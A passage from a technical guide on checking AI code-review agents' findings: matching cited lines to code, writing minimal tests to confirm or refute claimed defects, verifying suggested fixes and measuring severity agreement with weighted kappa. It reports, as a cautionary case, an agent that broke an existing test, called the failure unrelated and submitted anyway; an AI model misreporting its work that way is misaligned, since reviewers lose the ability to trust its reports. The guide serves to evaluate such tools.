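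GitHub's record of a comment includes a `commit_id` and an `original_commit_id`, as well as a `line` and an `original_line`. The first two steps should use the original values, unless the tool's log records which commit it read. GitHub can update a comment's position as the code changes, but any line number written in the comment's text stays the same. The comment may then appear beside line 220 while its text refers to line 215.

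GitHub may mark a comment as outdated if a later commit changes the commented line, even if the commit doesn't fix the defect. For example, renaming `rows` to `orders` on line 215 could make F3's comment outdated, but the connection would still leak.

The platform can also limit where a comment goes. GitHub attaches review comments to a part of the diff or to a whole file. If an agent finds a fault in code that the pull request didn't touch, the tool may have to put the comment on a nearby changed line. In that case, the comment's text is a better guide to the fault's location than the line it's attached to.

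### Symptoms and invented code

Sometimes the agent cites the place where a defect shows up instead of the place that causes it. In F3, the symptom would appear on line 213, when the database refuses a later request's connection. The cause is that nothing closes the connection when the query on line 215 fails. The reviewer can find the cause by asking which lines would have to change to remove the defect. In a larger program those lines may be in another file, so the reviewer should follow the function calls in both directions.

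Invented code is a different problem because there is no correct line to find. *HalluJudge* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing generated review comments with the diff, describes a related error in which a comment contradicts the code. In one example, the diff contradicted the comment by showing that the program called `.length()` directly on a request header. The tool scored the comment as completely misaligned.

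Code that is missing from the diff may still exist elsewhere. *OpenCodeReview* describes a review agent from Alibaba that filters its comments with a second model call, which is given only the diff and the comments. This call removes comments that the diff contradicts but keeps comments about code outside the diff, since the agent may have read that code. A human reviewer can settle many of these cases by searching the repository.

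A failed search for an exact quotation doesn't prove that the model invented the code, because models shorten and paraphrase. If F3 quoted `conn.execute(query)`, a search for the full quotation would fail, but a search for `conn.execute` would find line 215. The reviewer can refute the finding at this stage only if the claim depends on code that exists in neither version of the repository nor in the libraries it uses.

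### What the line says about the defect

A finding that gives the wrong line may still describe a real defect. The agent may have understood the bug but miscounted the lines, or other software may have put the comment in the wrong place. Automated checkers can also wrongly reject such findings. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested a review system at the video company Kuaishou on merge requests (another name for pull requests) that had caused real losses. In one setup, a model that validated the comments cut the share of known bugs the system reported from 31% to 20%. The researchers gave small errors in comment position as one of the reasons the model rejected valid findings.

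A correct line reference doesn't confirm a defect either. F2 and F4 both pointed to the relevant code, and both were false. Agents also tend to comment on changed lines, so in a small diff they will often hit the faulty one by chance. The hunk above has only two added lines, and any comment on the first would have the right location for F3, even if it were only about the name `rows`. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in CRBugBench, where agents that missed a bug had often commented on the right file.

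The location check is complete once the reviewer has found the code that the finding describes. Determining whether that code fails is a separate step that usually requires a test.

### How accurately models place comments

Few published studies measure how often review comments cite the right line. In the most direct measurement here, Lu and colleagues gave C++ code in three formats to a quantized (compressed) version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. The model gave valid line references for 90.5% of comments when the code had no line numbers, 92.7% when it came with a separate list of relative positions, and 91.1% when each line began with a number.

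The results table for these figures defines a success as a valid line "regardless of correctness", so a comment on the wrong line can count as a success. Code without line numbers still scored 90.5%, which also suggests that the measure is easy to satisfy. Lu and colleagues say that numbering each line gave the highest success rate, but their table shows a slightly higher rate for the separate list. The results suggest that 7% to 9% of references were unusable, and they don't show how many of the rest were right.

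Research on fault localisation, in which a model looks for the faulty lines in a program, gives some indirect evidence:

- *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found that models could often identify some of the suspicious lines. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, their success rate was close to zero for files with four or more faulty lines, even when they had the bug report.
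- *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) found that accuracy was highest for faults in the first quarter of the code and lowest for those in the last quarter.
- *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) reports that asking a model for line numbers often gave poor results, even with a number in front of every line.

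None of these studies tested comments on pull requests, and newer models may do better. The studies' results are still a reason to distrust bare line numbers, especially in long files.

In some tools, the model quotes the code instead of giving a line number. The agent in *OpenCodeReview* submits a code snippet with each comment, and ordinary software looks for it among the new-file lines of the diff. If that fails, the software searches the whole file, and if that also fails, a model tries to extract a better snippet. The *AACR-Bench* prompt likewise requires the smallest relevant piece of code and its side of the diff.

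Matching a snippet removes counting errors, but it can still lead to the wrong line when the same text occurs more than once. A file with ten database functions, for example, may contain `conn.close()` ten times. In such cases, the reviewer should check that the surrounding function fits the description in the finding.

### How strict a match to demand when scoring

A team that scores a tool has to decide how close a reference must be to the faulty code. Suppose a tool correctly describes five real bugs like F3 but makes each of the five mistakes in the table above once. If the rule is the same line, only the reference to line 216 passes, because the faulty statement covers lines 215 and 216. Recall is 20%. If the rule is the same function, the reference to line 219 also passes and recall is 40%. If the rule is the same file, all five pass and recall is 100%. Precision changes in the same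 way if the team counts each rejected finding as a false alarm.

Published tests use different matching rules. *AACR-Bench* counts a finding as correct only if the line ranges overlap and the content matches. On that benchmark, *OpenCodeReview* reports precision of 25% to 38% for its agent, depending on the model. A real finding with the wrong location lowers that figure as much as a false finding does.

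*CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) gives partial credit instead. A comment earns 70% of the location score for naming the right file, up to 15% for closeness to the right line, and another 15% for being in the same hunk. F3's reference to line 219 would score at least 85%, and a reference to line 4 of the same file would still score about 70%. A high average on this scale may therefore be weak evidence that comments are near the bug.

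When a finding is in the right file but more than five lines off, Kumar and colleagues send it to a model, which can award half a point. But the median diff in their set of injected bugs is only five lines long, so almost any comment on such a diff passes the location test. They also count a finding in a different file as a false alarm without further review, which penalises an agent that cites a symptom in one file when the cause is in another.

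For most teams, the best rule is to decide first whether the finding describes the known defect, and then require it to cite the same file, unless the symptom and the cause are in different files. Without the first step, a complaint about the name `tmp` in the same file would count as finding the connection leak.

The team should record separately whether the finding named the right function and whether it named the right line. This shows how much code the reviewer still has to search, which can be a lot even when the function is right. At Kuaishou, the functions affected by a change averaged about 95 lines.

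## Testing whether the claimed defect is real

After locating the code that a finding describes, the reviewer checks whether that code fails. The procedure has seven steps, and the reviewer can reject many findings before having to write a test.

1. Restate the finding as a claim that could be false: this input, by this path through the code, gives this wrong result.
2. Check that the input can reach the code in question.
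3. Look for guards elsewhere, such as a check in a calling function, a rule in the web framework or a constraint in the database.
4. Find out what the correct result is from a source other than the code or its comments.
5. Write the smallest test that will fail if the finding is right.
6. Run the test on the code from before the pull request and on the code with the change.
7. Record the claim as confirmed, refuted or undecided, and note whether a confirmed defect is pre-existing.

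Nobody can test the finding "Pagination may behave incorrectly" as written because it gives no input or result, whereas a test can settle "A request for page 1 returns order 51 first". If the reviewer can't work out an input from the comment or the code, the finding stays undecided until somebody provides one.

For steps 2 and 3, the reviewer traces the code to its callers, using `git grep -n "list_orders("` to list the calls. A guard in one caller protects only the requests that pass through that caller, so the reviewer has to check every caller before citing a guard to refute a finding.

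Good sources for step 4 include the issue that led to the change, the product's documentation, a published standard or the person responsible for the feature. Code comments are a poor source because whoever wrote a faulty line often wrote the comment above it too, and may have made the same mistake in both.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* gives an example of a finding that was easy to restate as a test. A pull request to python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots, added a check that rejects badly shaped keyboards. The review agent Codex commented that inputs such as `[1]` would raise an error when the function should return False. The comment includes the input, the claimed result and the expected one, so the test only has to call the function with `[1]` and check whether it raises an error or returns False.

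The test should be small because every extra line is another reason it might fail. *Echo* (2026), which presents a tool for turning bug reports into tests, gives its model three rules that also suit a human reviewer: use the fewest assertions that show the failure, reuse the report's own example if there is one, and follow the style of the project's existing tests.

### Four findings worked through

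According to F1, page 1 skips the first 50 orders. If that is correct, a test that requests page 1 for a customer with 60 orders will return orders 51 to 60. Any ordinary request reaches line 11, and nothing later in the function restores the missing orders. The shop's documentation numbers pages from 1, so page 1 should start with the first order.

```
def test_page_1_starts_with_first_order(db):
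    add_orders(db, customer="c1", ids=range(1, 61))
    result = list_orders(FakeRequest(customer_id="c1", page=1), db)
    ids = [row["id"] for row in result["orders"]]
    assert ids == list(range(1, 51))
```

`FakeRequest` and `add_orders` stand for whatever helpers the project's tests already use. With the change, the test fails because `ids` holds 51 to 60, which confirms F1. On the old code, it stops with an import error because the pull request adds `list_orders`. That error is unrelated to skipped orders and doesn't show that the defect existed before the change, so the reviewer has to read the error message as well as check whether the test passed.

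F2 claims that a page size of 0 reaches line 14 and causes a division by zero. Line 5 rejects any size below 1, and nothing between lines 5 and 14 changes the value. A short test checks that reading:

```
def test_size_zero_is_rejected(db):
    with pytest.raises(BadRequest):
        list_orders(FakeRequest(customer_id="c1", size=0), db)
```

The test passes, which refutes F2. One test is enough because the claim concerns a single input. The test also has to enter the code at the same point as real requests. If the reviewer copied line 14 into a test and set `size` to 0, the test would crash and seem to confirm a defect that no user could trigger.

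F4, the SQL injection, needs a more careful test. The claim is that a customer ID such as `x' OR '1'='1` returns other people's orders. The obvious test stores one order for another customer, sends the crafted ID and checks that the result is empty. This test passes whether or not the injection is real, because the bug in F1 skips the first 50 rows of any result.

The test works with sixty stored orders. The reviewer can check this by temporarily editing line 9 to paste the ID into the query, which makes the function return ten orders that belong to someone else. With the original line restored, it returns none. Because one attack string can't rule out all the others, the refutation of F4 rests mainly on the database library's manual, which covers every value. The test confirms that the code uses the placeholder as the manual describes.

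While testing F4, the reviewer may also come across the missing ownership check, since another customer's ordinary ID works where the crafted one fails.

According to F6, cached totals never expire. The reviewer can't tell from the code how old a total is allowed to be, so they rely on step 4. Suppose the documentation limits the age of order counts to one hour. The test stores 50 orders, calls `cached_total`, adds another order, moves the test clock forward two hours and calls `cached_total` again. The second call should return 51 but returns 50. If the documentation gave no limit, F6 would stay undecided until the team chose one.

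The reviewer can run that test on the old code with `git worktree add ../before $(git merge-base main HEAD)`, which copies the version the branch started from into a separate folder. `list_orders` doesn't exist in that version, so the test calls `cached_total` directly, and the test fails in the same way. F6 is a real defect that existed before the pull request, but the pull request gives it a new effect. When a customer has 51 orders and the cached total is 50, line 14 reports one page, so the customer may never see a link to the second.

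The two runs can combine in several ways:

| Before the change | After the change | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Confirmed, and new in this pull request |
| Code doesn't exist yet | Fails | Confirmed, and new in this pull request |
| Fails | Fails for the same reason | Confirmed, pre-existing |
| Fails | Passes | Refuted: the pull request fixed the defect |
| Passes | Passes | Refuted if the test would have caught the defect, otherwise undecided |

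*From Static to Dynamic* found that models may rely on outdated code or earlier comments, so the fourth row matters most when an agent reviews a pull request for the second or third time.

A review agent can write these tests, but the reviewer should check the expected result personally. A model that derives the expected result from line 11 might use order 51 as the correct start of page 1, and its test would pass. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a position paper, argues for human-written specifications as the outside reference. It cites a 2025 study in which model-written tests mostly targeted mistakes typical of models and neglected the more varied mistakes of human programmers.

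### When a test is hard to write

Many review comments can't be turned into a test that runs the code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* started with 1,313 human comments. GPT-5.2 judged 595 of them specific and verifiable, and turned 481 of those into tests that failed on the original code and passed on the author's revision. After a final filter, 234 tests remained, and only 42 of them run the code. The other 192 inspect the source text, for example to check whether a field now has a particular type. Such a test can show that the code was edited, but not that it was broken. The share of tests that run the code should be higher for findings that claim a bug, since many human comments are about wording or structure.

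Some defects, such as F3 (the connection left open after a database error), appear only under conditions that a normal test doesn't create, so the test has to create them on purpose. The test for F3 passes `list_orders` a fake connection whose `execute` method always raises an error, then checks whether the function called `close`. The function didn't call it, which confirms F3.

Race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first, need the same approach. Suppose a finding says that two customers can buy the last item in stock. The reviewer can test this by pausing two purchases just after both have read the stock level, then letting both continue. This is a better test than running them together and hoping they collide. If both succeed, that order of events does cause harm. The reviewer then has to check whether a lock or a database transaction prevents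 that order in the real system.

Clean runs are weak evidence against a rare race. If a race goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs will all succeed about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A defect may also fail to reproduce because the test machine has the wrong settings, too little data or a different library version. A passing test refutes a finding only if the test would have failed had the finding been right, as with the sixty orders for F4. Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

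A reviewer can usually test a security finding without building the whole attack, by testing the rule that the attack would break. For example, to confirm that an ownership check is missing, the reviewer can log in as one customer and request another's orders. This test should run on a test system with invented data. If a finding depends on a long series of steps, the reviewer can test each step separately. If any step is impossible, the attack can't work as described.

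A performance finding needs an input size and a limit, such as "with 10,000 orders, this page takes more than two seconds". The limit has to come from a target the team has agreed on, because any code is slow by some standard. Counting database queries is often more reliable than timing them, since the count doesn't vary with how busy the machine is. If a page makes 11 queries for 10 orders and 101 for 100, a finding that it makes one query per order is correct.

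Design findings seldom have a failing test, so the reviewer can ask instead for a checkable consequence, such as "adding a second currency would mean editing six files", or for the written rule that the code breaks. If there is neither, the finding is an opinion, perhaps a good one, and the right verdict is "undecided".

### Correct code that models reject

In F2 and F4, the agent reported defects in sound code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models do this. They took more than 700 small programming tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct solution and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each solution met its requirement, without running the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a fix as well.

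The table gives the share of correct solutions that each model rejected on MBPP, the largest of the three:

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

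Asking for a fix led to more wrong rejections than the bare question for every model on every benchmark. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. The models caught more bugs with the longer prompts. On MBPP, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 buggy solutions when it answered yes or no and almost none with the longest prompt, but the number of correct solutions it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

The prompt's wording may be part of the cause. It requires an explanation and a fix only if the answer is no, which could suggest that no is the expected answer. It also requires the verdict before the explanation, so the model answers first and then justifies its answer. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, also found that they routinely reject correct work, but asking for the reasoning before the verdict produced the largest improvement, so explanations don't always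 do harm.

Nor do these percentages carry over to current review agents. The models are old or small, the tasks are single short functions, and no model could run anything. Some rejections may even be fair, because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a benchmark's "correct" solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings of a vague requirement. What does carry over is the kind of mistake to look for. The researchers sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by their main complaint:

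| Complaint about correct code | Share | Step that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The logic is wrong, often with no example | 48.2% | Naming an input and a wrong result |
| The code breaks a requirement that nobody stated | 14.1% | Finding the correct behaviour |
| The code goes wrong at a boundary, such as the last item | 13.2% | Testing the boundary value |
| The code breaks a requirement that the model misread | 11.7% | Finding the correct behaviour |

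Complaints about style and speed were rare, so wrong rejections look like ordinary bug reports. A reviewer can't filter them out by ignoring nitpicks.

Even when a model is right that code is buggy, it may be wrong about the cause. For buggy solutions that the models correctly rejected, explanations described the symptom correctly in 91% to 100% of cases but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and benchmark. The second range probably understates how useful the explanations are. In the paper's example of a wrong diagnosis, a function that counts digits stops looping when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to that condition and said what it should be, but it described the problem as missing logic, while the answer key called it a wrong value. A programmer could have fixed the bug from that explanation. It is still sensible to confirm the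 symptom with a test before looking for the cause, and not to assume that the agent has found it.

Jin and Chen also tried to reduce wrong rejections by running the code. When a model rejected a solution and proposed a fix, their software ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed, the software usually overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while the share of buggy code accepted rose slightly in most cases. A team reviewing new code probably won't see as large a drop, because the benchmark's tests already contain the right answers, which a new pull request doesn't come with.

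The idea behind the remedy is still useful. If a finding is right and its fix works, there must be some input that makes the original and fixed code behave differently, and that input can be used as the test. For F2, an agent might propose returning zero pages when `size` is 0. But line 5 already rejects any request where `size` is 0, so the two versions behave the same on every request.

A second model can also raise false alarms because it doesn't know a library or tool. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, an experiment on cross-model review, Song (2026) classified 1,995 false alarms by keyword. In 136 of them, the reviewing model had flagged a feature or tool as non-existent, apparently because it was missing from that model's training data. Nobody checked the classification by hand. A claim that a function doesn't exist is among the easiest to test, either by checking the documentation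 for the version the project uses or by calling the function.

### Faulty code that models accept

The Selenium case from CRBugBench, described earlier, shows the opposite error. Every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was meant to do.

The comment and the description came from the same author and repeated the same belief, so they were not independent pieces of evidence. A reviewer or an agent had to work through the condition with an actual value, or run it, to find out what it did.

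The same thing could happen with the order list. Suppose the author had written `# page 1 starts with the first order` above line 11. The comment would correctly describe what the shop wants, and an agent might pass the line because of it. A test that requests page 1 would still get order 51 first.

*CodeCrash* (2025) shows how strong the effect can be. It added false comments to short programs and asked models to predict the output. In one case, GPT-4o traced the program step by step and reached the right result, but then accepted a comment saying that a line had no effect, even though its own trace contradicted this. GPT-4o is an old model, but the models that failed on Selenium were among the best available in mid-2026.

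How often this happens is unknown. Yang and colleagues found the Selenium case while reading a sample of 20 tasks closely, and they mention only a few cases of agents misled this way. An agent's approval of a line, whether stated or implied by silence, may therefore repeat the author's description of the code. Someone who rejects a finding may rely on that description too, but citing the comment that pages start at 1 doesn't refute F1.

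### A second model as a check

Writing a test takes time, so a reviewer may instead ask another model whether a finding is right. Song ran a controlled experiment on the related question of whether a different model finds errors that the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model and three others (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) reviewed the work under ten sets of conditions, across 900 sessions.

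The main comparison allows two reviews per piece of work. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, or 56.7%. Separately, those two reviews found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common:

56 + 64 − 35 = 85

GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two. This suggests that the mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer, not because it was a different model. Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces of work for which every session had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

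Different models did find more varied errors. Two sessions with different models shared 37% to 46% of their combined findings, compared with 52% to 62% for two sessions with the same model. But only ten of the pieces were code, and on those a single fresh review by Claude had a higher F1 score than any of the other models. The software that matched findings to errors could also give credit for a matching line number alone, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The 56.7% was the best result among the combinations of runs, and the lowest was 44.7%.

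In a larger test on real pull requests, Yang and colleagues found no advantage in mixing models. They had an agent combine three independent reviews into one. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised recall in the top five from 57.3% to 60.8%, averaged over the two halves of the public set. Combining reviews by three different models raised it to 59.8%. Both methods cost about three and a half times as much as a single review.

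Both experiments measure how many errors a second review adds, not whether a finding becomes more credible when another model agrees with it. That depends on how often the second model accepts a wrong finding. Suppose 50 of 100 findings are right, and the second model agrees with 45 of those. If it also agrees with 10 of the wrong ones, 45 of the 55 findings it supports are right, or 82%. If the two models tend to misread code in the same way and it agrees with 30 of the wrong ones, 45 of 75 are right, or 60%, which is little better than the original 50%.

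Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The exact figures don't transfer to code review, which isn't a multiple-choice test, but the reasons for the shared errors, such as similar training, apply there too.

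*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that supposedly let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how a program responds to malformed ones. A single test showed that the vulnerability didn't exist. Agents also unanimously rejected a real memory overflow in the colour-management library lcms2. A person overruled them, and the flaw now has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

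A reproduced failure is better evidence than agreement between models because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code. Even if many models misread line 5, a request with a page size of 0 would still get an error message rather than cause a crash. The test can also be wrong, but a person can read its few lines and rerun it. The reasons for a model's agreement are much harder to inspect.

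A second model is therefore more useful for finding an input that makes the code fail than for giving an opinion. The reviewer can then run the code on that input. When models disagree about a finding, it needs a test. *RTLReviewBench* recommends settling such disagreements by simulation, the hardware equivalent of running the code.

### Checking the suggested fix

Confirming a defect doesn't show that the suggested edit will fix it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* describes a pull request to PostHog, an analytics product, that limited a text field to 200 characters. A human reviewer wanted no limit because users might need more room. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting the restriction. A higher limit would only make the failure less frequent.

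An edit can also break code that worked. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, reports an experiment in which one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and a third acted on the review. In one case, Claude Opus correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads colours, and the change passed every test. The reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It ran the tests, described the failure as unrelated and submitted the change.

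Imbue then took 15 changes that already passed all their tests. The review agent commented on eight, and in six of those it only asked for more tests. After a third agent acted on the comments, one of the eight changes no longer worked. Eight changes are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Across the wider experiment, the average score didn't change significantly, more than 70% of runs kept the same score, and some improved because the review had found a real fault. Acting on a reasonable comment can therefore break working code, but the experiment doesn't show that it usually does.

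The damage came from edits that went beyond the comment. In a task from Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, the review agent raised three minor points. Given a short summary, Sonnet changed four lines and the code still passed 16 of its 17 tests. Given the full comments, which included several thousand characters of analysis, it changed 113 lines in eight files and the code passed only 8 tests. Over 64 runs, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after full comments and 19 after summaries, while Opus averaged 11 and 9. Telling the agent to make only the fixes it was confident about prevented the worst failures.

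A reviewer can check a fix in four steps. The first is to apply it on its own and rerun the test that confirmed the defect, which should now pass. The second is to repeat that test with other values. The third is to run the project's whole test suite and compare the failures with those from before the fix. A new failure counts against the fix until somebody has explained it, regardless of the cause the agent gives. The fourth is to read the fix and check how each changed line relates to the finding.

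The second step is easy to skip. Suppose the agent's fix for F1 replaces `page * size` on line 11 with `page * size - 50`. For page 1 at the default size of 50, the result is 0, and the test passes. But a customer who asks for page 3 with 20 orders per page should see orders 41 to 60, and this version starts at order 11. The right expression is `(page - 1) * size`, and a test with a different page and size would distinguish the two.

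## Checking the severity rating

After confirming a defect, the reviewer has to decide whether it should hold up the merge, which depends largely on its severity. A severity rating usually combines how much harm the defect does when it occurs, how likely it is to occur, how many users it reaches and how hard the damage is to undo.

Definitions of severity vary. Anthropic runs a public dashboard of security flaws that its models have found in open-source software. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines severity as "the assessor's rating of impact", which on a strict reading leaves out likelihood. Two people using different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about a bug and still rate its severity differently.

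Severity is separate from confidence, which is how sure someone is that the defect exists. F4, the SQL injection, would be disastrous if it were real, but the check refuted it. A "critical" label describes the harm the agent expects and doesn't show how strong the agent's evidence is.

Severity also differs from priority, the order in which a team fixes things. If the shop won't switch on the paged order list until next month, F1 is just as severe, but the team can first fix a less severe bug that customers are running into today.

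### A short rubric

Ratings are easier to compare when everyone answers the same questions. This rubric has three levels:

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm does it do? | A small nuisance | A feature fails or gives wrong results | Exposed or lost data, lost money, or an outage |
| How likely is it? | Only under rare conditions | In some ordinary use | In nearly all use, or whenever an attacker chooses |
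| How many users does it reach? | Only the person who triggers it | Some | Most, or anyone an attacker picks |
| How hard is it to undo? | A retry, a restart or the fix itself restores everything | Staff have to repair records by hand | Nobody can undo it |

The rating starts at the level for harm. It goes up one level if at least two of the other three answers are high, and down one level if at least two are low, but never above high or below low. A team can change the wording or the rule to suit its product, as long as it does so before rating begins.

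Applied to three of the findings on the order list, the rubric gives these results:

| Finding | Harm | Likelihood | Users | Undoing | Rating | Agent's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: page 1 skips 50 orders | Medium | High | High | Low | High | Low |
| F2: division by zero, if it were real | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Critical |
| F4: SQL injection, if it were real | High | High | High | High | High | Critical |

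F1 destroys no data, and fixing the code restores the list. But it happens on every request for page 1 and affects nearly every customer, which raises the rating from medium to high. The agent may have rated F1 low because the mistake in the code is a small arithmetic error.

F2 and F4 have no severity, because neither defect exists. Rating them as if they were real only tests the agent's labels, and the result matches the earlier judgement that "critical" was fair for F4 but not for F2. The missing ownership check is real and scores high on all four questions, but the agent never reported it.

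The rating for F3, the connection left open after an error, depends on how often the shop's database queries fail, which the diff doesn't show. If enough connections stay open, the whole shop could go down, so the harm is high. But this takes many failed queries and a restart clears it, so the rule lowers the rating to medium. If queries fail every day, the likelihood is no longer low and the rating stays high.

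### Rating without the tool's label

The check has five steps.

1. Confirm the defect. A refuted finding has no severity, and an undecided one should wait.
2. Hide the tool's label, along with words such as "critical" or "minor" in the comment.
3. Answer the four questions and write down the fact behind each answer, such as who can call the function.
4. Apply the rule and record the rating.
5. Reveal the label. Record whether the tool agreed, over-rated the defect or under-rated it, and by how many levels.

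In an everyday review, the reviewer has usually already seen the AI's severity label. Writing down the four answers before choosing a level still helps, because each answer needs a fact that the label doesn't supply. When measuring how accurate the AI's severity ratings are, a script can remove the labels, or a colleague who hasn't read the AI's review can rate the findings.

The order matters because people who see a number or a label before making a judgement tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who has read "critical" may look for ways the defect could be critical and agree with the label in borderline cases. The tool then looks more accurate than it is, because some of the agreement comes from its influence on the reviewer.

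Research on code review supports this precaution only indirectly. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that developers who started from an automated review concentrated on the lines it pointed to. The paper suggests that companies show the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. The experiment didn't test whether severity labels have a similar effect.

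### Measuring agreement on 50 findings

Suppose a team has confirmed 50 findings, and a developer has rated each one without seeing the tool's label. The rubric has no critical level, so the team counts the tool's "critical" labels as high.

| | Tool: high | Tool: medium | Tool: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: high | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Human: medium | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| Human: low | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
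| Total | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

The two ratings match on 8 + 8 + 10 = 26 findings, so exact agreement is 52%. The tool over-rated 22 findings and under-rated 2.

The developer agreed with only 8 of the tool's 20 "high" ratings. With so few findings, the long-run share could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The labels are still somewhat useful for sorting, since those 20 findings include 8 of the 10 that the developer rated high. The developer agreed with all ten "low" ratings, but ten is too few to rely on. Even if a quarter of the tool's "low" ratings were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors about 6% of the time.

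Lowering every label by one level wouldn't solve the problem. Exact agreement would rise only from 26 findings to 27, and none of the serious defects would have a high label any more.

The table also shows how much anchoring could distort the result. If the developer had seen the tool's labels first and adopted them for 10 of the 19 findings where the ratings were one level apart, exact agreement would have been 72%, with no change in the tool.

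Exact agreement also treats a miss by one level the same as a miss by two, and some of the matches would have happened by luck. Weighted kappa corrects for both by giving larger misses more weight and comparing the actual disagreement with what random labels would produce.

The first step is to add up how many levels apart the two ratings are for each finding. In the table, 19 findings are one level apart and 5 are two levels apart, so the total is 19 + 5 × 2 = 29.

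The next step is to imagine that the tool had handed out the same labels (20 high, 20 medium and 10 low) at random. The developer rated 25 findings low, so on average 25 × 20 / 50 = 10 of them would have received a "high" label by chance, each two levels off. The same calculation for every cell of the table gives a total of 47 levels. Then:

weighted kappa = 1 − 29/47 ≈ 0.38

The tool's labels disagreed with the developer's 38% less than random labels would have. As before, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

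This is the linear version, in which a miss by two levels counts twice as much as a miss by one. In the quadratic version it counts four times as much, and the same table gives a kappa of 0.45. The value is therefore hard to interpret unless the team states which weights it used.

Kappa also depends on how the ratings are spread over the levels. Suppose two people each rate 45 of 50 findings medium and 5 high, but only one finding is rated high by both. They match on 42 findings, or 84%, but they would be expected to match on 41 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. A team should look at the full table of ratings as well as kappa.

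### How far human ratings agree

The 0.38 depends on using one developer's ratings as the truth, but another developer might have rated the same findings differently. Tufano and colleagues asked two developers, with 16 and 7 years of experience, to rate issues from code reviews on a scale from 1 to 3. A 1 meant the code's author could leave the issue unfixed and still get approval, and a 3 meant the issue was a showstopper. The weighted kappa between the two developers' ratings was 0.315.

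When the two developers disagreed, their ratings were usually one level apart. They gave opposite ratings, a 1 and a 3, to only 5% of the issues. Many of the issues also concerned documentation or structure, where severity is more a matter of taste than it is for a crash. The comparison with 0.38 is rough because the two sets of issues are so different, but it suggests that a tool can disagree with a developer about as much as another developer would.

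Agreement was higher in CRBugBench, where Yang and colleagues had a language model rate the severity of the benchmark's known bugs. On a sample of 40 annotations, kappa between human and model was 0.64 on the full scale from low to critical, and 0.90 after the researchers merged critical with high and medium with low. If the two merged levels were equally common, a kappa of 0.90 would mean about two disagreements in 40, so one or two more would have lowered it noticeably. Known bugs are also probably easier to rate than findings an agent has only inferred from the code.

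Both studies support using a coarse scale. Two levels, "fix now" and "fix later", are enough to decide whether to merge. Three levels are useful for measuring a tool because they show how far off its ratings are. A ten-point scale would mostly record differences between raters.

Merging severity levels helps only when the disagreements are between the levels being merged. If the team merges medium and low in the table of 50, exact agreement rises to 72%, but kappa is still only 0.36 because the tool rated 12 medium or low defects as high, so its "high" label would still be unreliable on a two-level scale.

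A second developer should rate the same 50 findings before the team judges the tool. If the two developers' kappa is about 0.35, then the tool, at 0.38, agrees with the first developer about as well as a colleague does. The tool still over-rated 22 findings and under-rated only 2. That imbalance is far too large to be chance, so a "high" from this tool deserves more suspicion than a "low".

### Anthropic's comparisons on security findings

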